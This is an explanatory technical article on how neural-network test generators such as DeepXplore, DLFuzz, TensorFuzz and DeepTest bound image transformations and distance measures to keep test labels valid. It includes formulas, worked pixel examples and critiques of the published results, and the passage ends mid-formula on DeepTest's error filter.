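# How neural network test generators set bounds on image transformation parameters

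## What a bound on an image transformation does

A test generator for neural networks is a program that makes new test images from old ones. It takes a picture that a network already handles correctly, alters it (for instance, by rotating it a few degrees or darkening it), and checks whether the network still gives the right answer. Engineers want such programs because collecting and labelling new test images takes a lot of work. Altering an existing picture takes very little, and the old label still applies as long as the alteration has not changed the right answer. A bound is any rule that limits the alteration in order to keep the label correct.

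Early tools of this kind, including DeepXplore, DeepTest, DLFuzz, TensorFuzz and DeepHunter, date from 2017 to 2019. The networks they tested are outdated, but the method is still in use. *TestifAI* (2026) defines a test in much the same way, as a controlled change to an input that should not change its true label. It scores a classifier by the fraction of images it still classifies correctly after one such change or several combined.

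### The loop

*TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) describes how these programs run. The tool starts with a collection of seed images. It picks one, changes it at random, and feeds the generated image to the network. It then reads the network's output and some of its internal activity. If the activity is unlike any that the tool has stored, the tool adds the generated image to the collection and may alter it again later. If the output meets the user's condition, such as a wrong label, the tool adds the image to the list of failures. It repeats these steps until somebody stops it.

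The procedure comes from fuzzing, a way of finding bugs in ordinary software by running it on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 89 papers, describes the same cycle of seeds, mutation and feedback. The feedback is often neuron coverage, which *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced as the share of a network's neurons whose output rises above a threshold on at least one test image. If five of eight neurons do so, coverage is 62.5%. Tools that use this measure favour images that activate neurons that earlier tests did not, on the assumption that untested parts of a network may contain errors.

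A bug often crashes an ordinary program, and a fuzzer can detect the crash whatever the program is meant to do. A neural network that misreads a 7 returns another digit without crashing, so a test generator needs an oracle, a rule for deciding that an output is wrong. The oracle must work without a person looking at every image.

Testers usually check a network's output on a transformed image against a metamorphic relation, which describes how the output should behave when the input changes in a certain way. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) traces the idea to a 1998 proposal by T.Y. Chen and colleagues. A tester often knows such a relation even when they may not know the right output for a given input, and can use one relation to check millions of generated inputs. For a digit classifier, the relation is that the label stays the same. For a network that steers a car, Tian, Jana and colleagues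 (2017), who built DeepTest, expected the steering angle to stay roughly the same in rain, in fog, under different lighting, or after a small shift or rotation. In *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026), the relation is that the top search results for an altered query picture should belong to the same category as the original query.

*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) uses an oracle that compares one network's label for an image before and after the change, and treats a difference as proof that at least one label is wrong. This holds only if both images have the same correct label, a property called label preservation. DeepXplore depends less on this property because it shows the same generated image to several networks trained for the same task and reports the image if their answers differ. As long as the image is still recognisable,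 at least one network must then be wrong, even if the change altered the correct label. An unrecognisable image has no correct label, so disagreement about it doesn't prove an error.

### When the right answer changes

A handwritten 6 turned upside down becomes a 9, so a network that classifies it as a 9 is correct. A tool whose oracle requires the original label will still report a failure, but this false failure is due more to the tool's settings than to the network.

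People who train networks face the same problem when they use the same transformations to enlarge their training sets. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) describes large rotations as usually unsafe for digits such as 6 and 9, but reports that rotations between 1° and 30° can help on most image classification tasks. *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020) removed all rotations when training on photographs of house numbers. It also removed sideways shifts, because an 8 shifted halfway out of the frame looks like a 3.

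Driving is harder, because the label is a steering angle and a small change of view can alter it. If a car is pointing straight down its lane, the correct action is to hold the wheel steady, but if the car is turned a few degrees to the right, the correct action is to steer left. To teach their network at NVIDIA to make such corrections, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016), in *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, added training images that simulated a car off the lane's centre or turned away from the road's direction. They relabelled each image with the steering that would bring the car back to the right position and heading within two seconds. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (2023) likewise transformed the labels for camera shifts of up to one metre and turns of up to 5°, whereas rotating a handwritten 6 by 5° would leave its label unchanged.

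The comparison is not exact, because both driving projects changed the direction in which the camera faces, which alters the perspective of the scene, while DeepTest rotates the flat picture, which tilts the horizon. It is much less obvious what a driver should do differently when the picture is tilted. Tian's team acknowledged that after a rotation of 30°, it is hard to define the correct behaviour automatically without knowing what the picture contains.

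A transformation can change an image's label and still produce a valid image. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) calls an image valid if a person can confidently give it a label that belongs to the task. The upside-down 6 is valid because it reads as a 9, which is also a digit. Validity matters because a network cannot reject a bad input. A square-root function can reject a negative number, but a classifier of animal pictures will label a photograph of a car as an animal. A valid image does not have to be realistic, since a crudely edited picture of a dog may still be recognisable as a dog.

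A test generator can produce mostly valid images that rarely keep their original label, as one of Riccio and Tonella's results shows. They ran a generator called Sinvad, which alters an image's compressed representation inside a generative model instead of its pixels, on house-number pictures that all showed a 5. Two people judged each generated image. Excluding the images on which they disagreed, 90% were valid, but only 9% of the valid ones still showed a 5. A filter that checked only validity would have kept most of these images, including nearly all of the false failures. Automated validity checkers test whether an image resembles the training data and ignore its label, so *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) paid 364 people to look at the images instead.

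### The transformations as formulas

*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) sorts common image transformations into two groups. Pixel-value transformations (brightness, contrast, blur and noise) change the numbers stored in the pixels and leave objects where they are. Affine transformations (translation, scaling, shearing and rotation) move the pixels while keeping straight lines straight.

A greyscale image is a grid of numbers, commonly running from 0 for black to 255 for white. If *I*(*x*, *y*) is the value at column *x* and row *y*, a change of brightness adds a constant β to every pixel, and a change of contrast multiplies every pixel by a constant α:

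$$I'(x,y) = I(x,y) + \beta \qquad\qquad I'(x,y) = \alpha \, I(x,y)$$

Adding β = 40 to pixel values of 20 and 100 gives 60 and 140, so the difference between them stays at 80. Multiplying them by α = 1.5 gives 30 and 150, which widens the difference to 120. Results above 255 are set to 255, so a contrast change can destroy information. At α = 1.5, pixel values of 200 and 230 both become 255, and any detail that depended on the difference between them is lost.

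An affine transformation works on positions. It sends the pixel at (*x*, *y*) to a new place (*x*′, *y*′) by means of a matrix *M* with two rows and three columns:

$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = M \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

| Transformation | Matrix *M* | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \end{bmatrix}$ | distance moved along each axis |
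| Scaling | $\begin{bmatrix} s_x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_y & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | scale factor along each axis |
| Shearing | $\begin{bmatrix} 1 & s_x & 0 \\ s_y & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | shear factor along each axis |
| Rotation | $\begin{bmatrix} \cos\theta & -\sin\theta & 0 \\ \sin\theta & \cos\theta & 0 \end{bmatrix}$ | angle θ |

The rotation matrix in this form rotates the image about the point (0, 0), which in most image software is the top left corner. Rotating it about its centre requires either suitable values in the third column or coordinates measured from the centre. With centred coordinates and θ = 180°, the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0, so every pixel moves from (*x*, *y*) to (−*x*, −*y*), and the 6 becomes a 9. The algebra is the same for angles that leave the digit's meaning unchanged, so the limit on θ has to come from knowledge of digits.

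### Measuring the change between two images

Another way to limit an alteration is to cap how much the altered picture differs from the original. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the three measures of difference in common use. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. L-infinity is the largest change to any single pixel.

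Here is a uniform grey image of nine pixels, with a copy in which two pixels have changed:

```
seed image            generated image
100  100  100          60  100  100
100  100  100         100  130  100
100  100  100         100  100  100
```

One pixel fell by 40 and another rose by 30.

| Measure | Calculation | On a 0–255 scale | On a 0–1 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | two pixels differ | 2 | 2 |
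| L2 | √(40² + 30²) | 50 | 0.196 |
| L-infinity | the larger of 40 and 30 | 40 | 0.157 |

The last column describes the same pair of pictures after dividing every pixel value by 255, as many programs do before feeding an image to a network. L0 stays the same because it is a count. The other two shrink by a factor of 255, so a limit on them is meaningless without the scale. On a 0–255 scale, an L-infinity limit of 1 lets each pixel change by only one grey level, which nobody would notice, but on a 0–1 scale it excludes no image, because every pixel can go from black to white.

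Carlini and Wagner report their distances on the 0–1 scale. *Foolbox* (2017), a software library for testing robustness, automatically divides by the allowed range, but its mean squared distance also divides by the number of values and takes no square root. For the pair above, this gives about 0.004, compared with an L2 distance of 0.196 on the same scale. Colour images require another choice because each pixel holds three numbers. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel as changed once if any of the three differs.

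Carlini and Wagner say that none of these measures matches human perception perfectly. Brightening all nine pixels of the grey image by 40 still gives an L-infinity of 40, but L0 rises to 9 and L2 to 120. By L2, this is a far bigger change than the two stray pixels, though most people would call it the same picture in better light.

### Where to put the limit

Xie and colleagues describe a tradeoff in choosing any bound. With a very narrow, or conservative, bound, the generated image keeps its meaning but is almost identical to the original, so the network will probably handle it correctly again. With a very wide, or aggressive, bound, the tool finds more failures, but more of them are likely to be meaningless. A long list of failures can therefore come from a weak network or a wide bound, and the number of failures alone is not enough to tell which.

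The simplest approach is to bound the parameter itself, such as the degrees of rotation or the pixels of shift. *No Routing Needed Between Capsules* (2020) did this when training on handwritten digits. It limited random shifts to 2 pixels because the margins around the digits vary in width within the 28 × 28 frames, and a longer shift could cut off part of a digit and change its class. It also points out that a program could measure the margin in each image and allow exactly that much movement. A single limit for a whole dataset has to suit the seed image with the least room, so it is stricter than necessary for the rest.

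A tool can instead bound the resulting pixel difference, whatever produced it. TensorFuzz can add random noise while keeping the L-infinity distance from the seed within a limit that the user picks, in the hope that the image stays in its original class. This approach suits noise and brightness changes but works badly for transformations that move pixels. If the white left-hand column of an otherwise black 3×3 image shifts one pixel to the right, a person sees the same stripe slightly displaced, but six of the nine pixels have changed (L0) and the largest change (L-infinity) is 255, the maximum. Both measures compare pixels at the same position in the two images, and after the shift those pixels no longer show the same part of the scene. For this reason, Xie and colleagues apply their pixel limits only to pixel-value transformations.

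Because the loop puts generated images back into the collection, a tool can alter the same picture repeatedly, and the total change can exceed the limit on each transformation. If each rotation may be up to 20°, three in a row can reach 60°. When TensorFuzz constrains noise, it avoids this by measuring the difference from the original seed rather than from the latest version. DeepHunter allows only one affine transformation per image, regardless of how many pixel-value changes it also applies.

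Restricting the sequence of transformations can greatly reduce the number of failures a test generator finds. In one DeepHunter experiment on ResNet-20, a network for classifying small photographs, the search soon stopped finding images that raised neuron coverage. It then added no more images to its collection and applied only single transformations to the ones it already had. It reported no failures, which Xie and colleagues attribute to how little one transformation can do under their conservative settings. With five other coverage measures guiding the search, DeepHunter reported between 6,100 and 7,900 failures on the same network.

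## Constraints on gradient-based changes in DeepXplore and DLFuzz

TensorFuzz alters images at random and keeps the useful ones. DeepXplore and DLFuzz instead calculate which change will most affect a network's output, then apply it. They need fewer attempts to find a failure but depend more on their bounds, because the quickest way to make a network classify an 8 as a 3 may be to erase the left side of the 8, which turns it into a 3. DeepXplore restricts the kind of change but allows large ones, while DLFuzz allows any pattern of change but is designed to keep it too small to see.

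### Following the gradient

A classifier turns an image's pixel values into a score for each possible label. A program can calculate how fast any of these scores changes as a given pixel gets slightly brighter. The gradient of a score is the list of these rates, one per pixel. A positive rate means that brightening the pixel raises the score, and a negative rate means that darkening it does. Training uses a similar calculation to adjust the network's weights, but DeepXplore and DLFuzz keep the weights fixed and adjust the image.

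DeepXplore starts with several networks that agree about a seed image, for instance that it shows a car. It picks one network at random and looks for an altered image that this network no longer calls a car while the others still do. To find one, it tries to increase this quantity:

$$\sum_{k \neq j} F_k(x)[c] \;-\; \lambda_1 F_j(x)[c] \;+\; \lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

Here *c* is the original label, *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is network *k*'s confidence in that label for image *x*, and *j* is the network picked at random. The last term, *f*ₙ(*x*), is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet, so raising it tends to increase neuron coverage. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ balance the terms, and Pei and colleagues used λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 0.1 for images.

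At each step, DeepXplore computes the gradient *G* of this quantity and replaces the image *x* with *x* + *sG*, where *s* is the step size. Without a constraint, this would change each pixel by a different amount. DeepXplore therefore edits *G* just before the addition so that the step can make only a permitted kind of change. The seed image satisfies the constraint, so if every step respects it, every later image does too. Pei and colleagues considered building the constraints into the optimisation, but found that most did not fit, and wrote simple rules for editing the gradient instead.

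### DeepXplore's three image constraints

The grids below show a made-up gradient for a nine-pixel image and what remains of it under each of the three constraints. The rectangle and the patch are both 2 × 2 pixels here.

```
gradient        lighting        one rectangle   dark patch
 4  -1  -2      -1  -1  -1       4  -1   0       0   0   0
 3   2  -6      -1  -1  -1       3   2   0       0   2  -6
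-1  -3  -5      -1  -1  -1       0   0   0       0  -3  -5
```

DeepXplore's lighting constraint makes the whole image brighter or darker, depending on the sign of the average gradient over all pixels. In the example, the average is −1, so every pixel darkens by the same amount, including the three with positive gradients.

The rectangle constraint confines the change to one block of *m* × *n* pixels, which simulates something covering part of the lens, either by accident or because an attacker put it there. DeepXplore can place the block anywhere in the image. Each pixel in the block changes according to its own gradient, so in the example three pixels brighten and one darkens. The result can be a patterned patch that looks more like a sticker designed to confuse the network than a finger over the lens.

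The dark-patch constraint simulates specks of dirt. At each step, DeepXplore picks a small square of *m* × *m* pixels and averages the gradient inside it. If the average is positive, it leaves the square alone, and otherwise it applies the gradient there. The next step can use a different square, so the specks accumulate. Pei and colleagues intended the constraint only to darken pixels, but their published rule checks only the average. The square at the bottom right of the example has an average gradient of −3, so DeepXplore applies the gradient there, although one of the four pixels has a gradient of +2 and would brighten.

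Pei and colleagues justify all three constraints on the grounds that a camera should be physically able to produce the image. They apply similar reasoning to other files, requiring, for example, that an altered PDF still open in a PDF viewer. This requirement suggests that the image could occur, but it does not guarantee that its label stays correct. A camera in an unlit tunnel can produce a completely black picture, from which nobody could tell which way to steer. Dirt can also change a label. In MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, the strokes are white on black, so a dark patch erases any stroke it covers but does not affect the background.

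DeepXplore can allow visible changes because it compares several networks. Earlier researchers had studied adversarial examples, which are images with small, calculated changes that make a network err. Pei and colleagues point out that methods for generating these examples must either keep the change invisible or have a person check each image, whereas disagreement between networks can reveal an error even if the right answer has changed.

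### How far DeepXplore's steps can add up

None of the three constraints limits the total change. DeepXplore's published algorithm keeps altering a seed image until the networks disagree, with no maximum number of steps or distance from the seed. The only limit on the size of the change is that pixel values must stay between 0 and 255, which is true of every possible image.

DeepXplore uses a step size of 10 for images and describes a lighting step as shifting every pixel by the step size. If that means 10 grey levels on the 0–255 scale, 26 steps in the same direction turn any image completely black or white. Detail disappears long before that, because pixels that reach 0 or 255 stop changing while the others keep moving towards the same value.

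One of their experiments shows how many steps the search can take. They trained slightly different copies of LeNet-1, a small digit classifier, and counted the steps until DeepXplore found an image on which a copy and the original disagreed. When the networks differed by four filters, or small pattern detectors, in each layer, it took 19 steps on average. When they had the same design but their training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000, it took 616 steps. When the training sets differed by a single image, DeepXplore had found no disagreement after 1,000 steps, and the experimenters stopped the search. The number of steps therefore depended heavily on how similar the networks were, which is unrelated to how much a digit can change before it becomes unreadable. Hundreds of 10-level steps in one direction would have left a blank image, so either the direction kept reversing or the actual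 steps were smaller. Pei and colleagues do not report how bright or dark the final images were.

DeepXplore chose the step size and other settings to maximise neuron coverage and the rate of finding disagreements. Label preservation was not a criterion. With these settings and 2,000 seed images per network, DeepXplore reported between 827 and 1,968 disagreements on three digit classifiers, between 1,720 and 1,930 on three steering networks, and between 1,969 and 1,996 on three classifiers of ImageNet photographs, where almost every seed led to a reported failure.

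All of these counts come from the lighting constraint. Pei and colleagues used the rectangle and the dark patches only for a set of example pictures, so their figures don't measure how often occlusion causes failures. They give the sizes of the rectangles only as *m* × *n* and *m* × *m*, and the instructions they released with the code don't give numbers either. The sizes matter because a 3 × 3 patch covers about 1% of a 28 × 28 digit image, while a 14 × 14 patch covers a quarter of it.

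Pei and colleagues counted larger changes as an advantage when they measured the diversity of the generated digits. Their measure was the average L1 distance from the seed, which is the sum of the absolute pixel changes. In the first of three runs, rewarding neuron coverage raised this average from 238 to 283, while the number of disagreements fell from 871 to 776. They considered this worthwhile because a tool can inflate its count by making tiny changes to an image that already causes a failure. But the seed's label is also more likely to be wrong for an image that is further from the seed, and L1 distance cannot distinguish this from greater diversity.

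### DLFuzz's limit of 0.02

DLFuzz tests one network at a time, so its oracle depends on the changed image keeping its original label. Guo and colleagues therefore designed DLFuzz to make imperceptible changes. If a person cannot see any difference between two images, both should have the same label.

DLFuzz also follows a gradient. By default, it adds up the network's confidence in the four labels ranked just below the original one, subtracts its confidence in the original label, and adds a weighted sum of the outputs of ten neurons selected to activate. It then changes the image to increase this total. The L2 distance from the seed must stay below 0.02, but the change is not restricted to a rectangle or a uniform shift.

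A distance of 0.02 means little until one knows what it is a fraction of. Guo and colleagues say that they compute the distance in the same way as an earlier method for finding adversarial examples. That method comes from Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, who divide the L2 size of the change by the L2 size of the original image:

$$\frac{\lVert x' - x \rVert_2}{\lVert x \rVert_2} < 0.02$$

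The numerator is the L2 distance between the generated image *x*′ and the seed *x*, and the denominator is the seed's L2 distance from an all-black image. For a seed of nine grey pixels, each with a value of 100, the denominator is √(9 × 100²) = 300. Changing one pixel by 40 and another by 30 gives an L2 distance of 50. Dividing that by 300 gives 0.167, about eight times the limit. The limit allows an L2 distance of just under 6, enough to shift all nine pixels by almost 2 grey levels or a single pixel by almost 6.

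Dividing by the size of the seed makes the ratio the same whether pixels run from 0 to 255 or from 0 to 1. It also makes the limit depend on the seed's brightness. If the nine pixels each had a value of 25 instead of 100, the limit would allow a uniform shift of only half a grey level.

The distances that Guo and colleagues report for photographs confirm that they used a ratio. DeepXplore's average distance on ImageNet was 0.0817, and they describe its changes as visible. An ordinary L2 distance of 0.0817 would be far too small to see. The ImageNet classifiers take colour images of 224 × 224 pixels, with about 150,000 values in each, so shifting every value by one grey level, which nobody would notice, already gives an ordinary L2 distance of 1.5 on the 0–1 scale. As a ratio, 0.0817 corresponds to a shift of about 10 grey levels on a uniform grey image with a value of 125.

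### Which images the limit applies to

DLFuzz keeps a list of images, which at first contains only the seed. It takes an image from the list, computes the gradient, and changes the image a few times. After each change it makes two separate checks. If the new image has raised neuron coverage by enough and is within 0.02 of the seed, DLFuzz adds it to the list. If the network's label has changed, DLFuzz records the image as a failure, regardless of its distance from the seed, and stops that series of changes.

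In the published algorithm, therefore, the limit of 0.02 restricts which images the search may continue from, but not which images are added to the list of failures. The reported averages fit this reading: on two of the MNIST networks, the failures had average distances of 0.28 and 0.27, about 14 times the limit. If DLFuzz had applied the limit to every failure, the average could not have exceeded 0.02.

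The DeepFool results explain why DLFuzz's limit of 0.02 could hardly have worked as a filter on digits. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. On MNIST, the changes they found for a LeNet classifier averaged 0.20, ten times DLFuzz's limit. On ImageNet, they averaged 0.0027 for one network and 0.0019 for another, well below the limit. These networks were not identical to the ones in the DLFuzz experiments, and some images need smaller changes than the average, but the difference is large enough to suggest that strictly enforcing the limit would have removed nearly all of the MNIST failures and left plenty on ImageNet. DLFuzz's average distances on the three ImageNet networks were 0.0167, 0.0154 and 0.0097, all below the limit.

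DLFuzz makes only a few changes to each image, which does limit how far its failures can be from the seed. The default is three, and the example commands in Guo and colleagues' code release use three for ImageNet and five for MNIST. An image on the list is always within 0.02 of the seed, because DLFuzz measures distance from the seed rather than from the previous version. A failure can therefore be no further away than 0.02 plus the size of the last few steps. To reach an average distance of 0.28 in five steps, a typical step must have been about 0.05, so a single step could exceed the 0.02 limit. On MNIST, the step size seems to have limited the change more than the official bound did, but the paper does not list it among its settings.

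### Comparing the distances

Guo and colleagues ran both tools on the same six networks, with 20 seed images for each. They report that DLFuzz's changes were 80% to 97% smaller than DeepXplore's.

| Networks | Average distance, DeepXplore | Average distance, DLFuzz |
|---|---|---|
| Two MNIST classifiers | 8.26 | 0.28 and 0.27 |
| Three ImageNet classifiers | 0.0817 | 0.0167, 0.0154 and 0.0097 |

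The figure of 8.26 is hard to interpret. If it is a ratio, the change was about eight times as large as the seed image. The largest possible change, turning an all-black digit frame all white, has an L2 norm of 28 on the 0–1 scale. For the ratio to reach 8.26, the seed's L2 norm could be at most 3.4, or no more than 11 fully white pixels. Handwritten digits in this dataset usually cover a hundred pixels or more.

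One possible explanation is that DeepXplore's pixel values had gone outside the valid range when Guo and colleagues measured them. Another is that they did not divide this figure by the size of the seed. An ordinary L2 distance of 8.26 corresponds to a uniform shift of 0.295 on the 0–1 scale, or about 75 grey levels. This would agree well with the L1 distances of 171 to 283 that Pei and colleagues measured across their runs. If those are also on the 0–1 scale, pixels changed by 0.22 to 0.36 on average.

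If 8.26 was not divided by the L2 size of the original image, dividing it by about 9, the L2 size of a typical MNIST digit, gives a ratio of roughly 0.9. DeepXplore's changes would then be about three times as large as DLFuzz's, instead of 29 times. The published figures are not enough to determine which explanation is correct. The ImageNet comparison does not have this problem, and DeepXplore's changes there were between five and eight times as large as DLFuzz's.

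Even a correctly calculated L2 distance is an unfair measure for a tool that changes brightness, because shifting each of *N* pixels by *d* grey levels gives a distance of *d*√*N*. On a 28 × 28 digit, brightening every pixel by 20 levels gives a distance of 560, about the same as the 570 from turning five pixels from black to white. Most people would barely notice the brightening, but five white pixels in the right place might close a gap in a stroke and make the digit look like a different one.

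A shift of 75 levels visibly turns the black background behind a white digit dark grey. The digit is still easy to read, so its label remains correct despite the large distance from the original image. Guo and colleagues are right that smaller changes give a stronger guarantee that an image keeps its identity, but this does not mean that DeepXplore's larger changes broke it.

*Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (2020) later compared three variants of DeepXplore with DLFuzz and a new tool called DAEGEN, and found that distance also depends on which constraint DeepXplore uses. On MNIST, the best DeepXplore variant was "blackout", presumably the one with dark patches. Its images had a lower L2 distance than those of the other two variants, as one would expect from a constraint that changes only a few small areas. But dark patches can also erase part of a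 digit, so the variant with the lowest distance is not necessarily the most likely to preserve the label. DLFuzz found adversarial examples in 91.8% of the MNIST cases, also at fairly low distances.

### Comparing the numbers of failures

DLFuzz also reported more adversarial images than DeepXplore from the same seeds. On two of the digit networks, it produced 47 and 54 images from 20 seeds, while DeepXplore produced 20 on each. On one ImageNet network, DLFuzz produced 89 and DeepXplore produced 13. Guo and colleagues reported an average increase of 339% across all six networks.

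Part of this difference comes from how the two algorithms stop. DeepXplore moves on to the next seed as soon as the networks disagree, so one pass through 20 seeds can give at most 20 images, and its score of 20 on the digit networks may be that maximum. DLFuzz can keep several altered versions of a seed and record a failure from each, and some of its 47 images must share a seed. Pei and colleagues had already warned that such counts are a poor measure of test quality, because many of the images may have the same cause.

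The tools also count failures differently. DeepXplore counts a failure only when one network changes its prediction and another does not, so it misses any mistake that all the networks share. DLFuzz requires only one network to change its prediction, so it could report more failures than DeepXplore even from the same images.

### The check of 366 images

Guo and colleagues also examined all 366 adversarial images generated by DLFuzz themselves and found none that had changed its identity. They describe the images as nearly the same as the originals and the changes as imperceptible.

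This is better evidence than the limit of 0.02, which did not apply to the recorded failures. It is most convincing for the photographs, where the average distances were below 0.02 anyway. For the digits, "imperceptible" seems too strong. A ratio of 0.28 on a typical MNIST digit is equivalent to shifting every pixel by about 24 grey levels, and irregular changes of that size would probably show against a black background. A digit with visible speckles can still be perfectly readable, though, as the oracle requires.

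The tool's developers checked the images themselves, and they do not report how many of them judged each image or whether they saw the seed image beside it. Someone who has just seen a 4 is more likely to read a damaged copy as a 4 than someone who sees only the copy. Even a flawless result on 366 images does not rule out a small rate of changed labels. Independent audits of both tools' images came later.

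## Fixed parameter ranges and the error filter in DeepTest

In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues picked a list of ordinary transformations, fixed a set of strengths for each, and applied them to pictures from a car's front camera, without following a gradient. Some of those strengths plausibly change what the driver ought to do, so the team added a filter that discards a setting when the network's average error on it rises too far. The filter removes some bad settings, but it relies on the performance of the network under test to identify them.

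DeepTest evaluated three networks, Rambo, Chauffeur and Epoch, which had come second, third and sixth in a self-driving competition run by the online school Udacity. Each network predicts a steering angle from camera frames. The car's wheels turn at most 25° to either side, and DeepTest divides the angles by 25 so they range from −1 to 1.

### The table of ranges

| Transformation | Parameter | Values |
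|---|---|---|
| Translation | pixels moved (right, down) | (10, 10) to (100, 100), in steps of (10, 10) |
| Scaling | factor along both axes | 1.5 to 6, in steps of 0.5 |
| Shearing | horizontal shear factor | −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 |
| Rotation | angle | 3° to 30°, in steps of 3° |
| Contrast | gain α | 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 |
| Brightness | constant β | +10 to +100, in steps of 10 |
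| Averaging blur | kernel size | 3 × 3, 4 × 4, 5 × 5, 6 × 6 |
| Gaussian blur | kernel size | 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 |
| Median blur | kernel size | 3, 5 |
| Bilateral blur | diameter and two smoothing strengths | 9, 75, 75 |

A blur replaces each pixel with a mixture of its neighbours, and the kernel is the block of neighbours it uses. The four kinds of blur together count as one of seven transformations, each with ten settings. The paper prints the 3 × 3 Gaussian kernel twice, apparently by mistake. The team applied all 70 settings to 1,000 seed images, which produced 70,000 images.

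Most of DeepTest's parameter ranges change the image in only one direction. Images are only brightened, so the table includes no dark conditions such as dusk or a tunnel. Contrast only increases, and scaling only enlarges the image. Every shear leans the same way, and every translation moves the image right and down by equal amounts. Every rotation is anticlockwise, so a network that fails only on clockwise rotations would pass all ten rotation tests.

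The transformations at the upper ends of the ranges change the image greatly. At a contrast gain of 3.0, every pixel value of 85 or more becomes 255, so a road surface with a value of 100 and a lane marking with a value of 200 both turn white, and the marking disappears. A shear factor of −1.0 moves each row left by its distance from the top of the image, so an upright post leans at 45°. A 30° rotation tilts the horizon as much as a steep turn in an aircraft does.

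Tian and colleagues give no reason for any particular endpoint. They say transformations should be realistic, because errors on images no camera would take are not much use, and that affine transformations imitate changes in camera perspective or the movement of objects. This explains why they include rotation but not why they stop at 30°. The 30° limit also seems inconsistent with their own doubts about the correct behaviour at that angle, since they expect the steering angle to stay stable only under affine transformations with small parameter values.

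One likely explanation is that the ranges were chosen for another purpose. The paper introduces them for experiments on neuron coverage, which test whether different transformations activate different neurons. In those experiments, a generated image doesn't need to keep its label, and a wide range is an advantage. The label matters only when the team counts errors, and the filter then has to handle any images whose original labels no longer apply.

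### One setting, three different tests

The effect of a 100-pixel shift depends on the size of the image. In a 640 × 480 image, 100 pixels is 16% of the width and 21% of the height. In a 256 × 192 image, it is 39% of the width and 52% of the height.

In the team's own experiments, the scripts released as ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest* apply the translation to the camera image before shrinking it for Chauffeur and Epoch. For Rambo, they apply it after shrinking, to images of 256 × 192 pixels. If the camera frames are larger than that, the same row of the table is a much harsher test for Rambo.

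Rambo also works on the differences between successive frames, and the script adds the brightness constant to these difference images. This imitates a scene that suddenly lights up from one frame to the next, as at the mouth of a tunnel, rather than a sunny day. A brighter camera exposure would add the same constant to both frames and leave their difference unchanged, except at pixels that hit the maximum.

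When the scripts scale an image, they enlarge the frame along with the picture. If the frame stayed the same size, a factor of 6 would leave only a thirty-sixth of the picture in view. Chauffeur's and Rambo's programs then shrink the enlarged image back to their usual input size, which almost completely undoes the scaling. Epoch's program cuts off the top 200 rows before shrinking the image. That removes 42% of a 480-row frame but only 7% of one enlarged to 2,880 rows, so Epoch gets much more sky than usual.

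The published results fit this reading of the code. Scaling raised neuron coverage by a median of 93% on Epoch, but by less than 1% on Chauffeur and by between 0.4% and 4% on Rambo's three parts. It produced ten reported errors on Epoch and none on the other two models. The test had hardly changed the inputs to Chauffeur and Rambo, but a reader of the paper could easily take these results as evidence that both models cope well with enlarged scenes.

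### How large an error counts

A steering network outputs a number rather than a class label, so DeepTest cannot detect errors by checking whether the label has changed. Tian and colleagues point out that a car can safely follow slightly different angles on the same stretch of road. An oracle that accepted only the exact original angle would therefore report many harmless differences, while one that accepted too wide a range would miss real errors.

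Their compromise depends on how accurate the network is on unaltered pictures. They compute its mean squared error there: for each picture, take the difference between the network's angle and the human driver's, square it, and average the results. A generated image passes if

$$(\hat\theta_i - \theta_{ti})^2 \le \lambda \cdot \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}$$

where θ̂ᵢ is the angle that the human driver chose for seed image *i*, θₜᵢ is the network's angle for the altered image, and MSE_orig is the mean squared error on the originals. The constant λ sets how many times the usual error the oracle tolerates. The comparison is with the human's angle and not with the network's earlier answer, so the oracle assumes that the driver would have steered the same way if the scene had looked like the altered picture.

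The paper gives Chauffeur's mean squared error as 0.06. If λ is 5, the limit on the squared error is 5 × 0.06 = 0.30. This allows an error of about 0.55, or 13.7° on a scale where 1 stands for 25°. If the driver was going straight ahead, the correct value is 0. An output of 0.5 (12.5°) for a brightened copy of the image then has a squared error of 0.25, so the image passes. An output of 0.6 (15°) has a squared error of 0.36, so DeepTest reports a failure.

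At this setting, the oracle accepts a steering error of 12°, which on a fast road would soon put a car in the next lane. The tolerance is also wider for less accurate networks. Epoch's error on the original images is 0.10, which allows it to be off by 17.7°, whereas Rambo's is 0.05, which allows 12.5°. If both are 15° off on the same image, only Rambo's error counts as a failure. Comparing the networks by number of failures therefore makes the least accurate one look better than it is.

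### The filter

The oracle alone would report a great many false failures on images whose correct answer has changed. To reduce them, Tian and colleagues apply a second rule to whole settings, such as "rotation by 30°" or "brightness +40". They compute the network's mean squared error over all images with that setting, still using the human angles from the seeds, and count the setting's failures only if

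$$\left|\mathrm{MSE}_{(\text{trans},\,\text{param})} - \mathrm{MSE}_{\text{orig}}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

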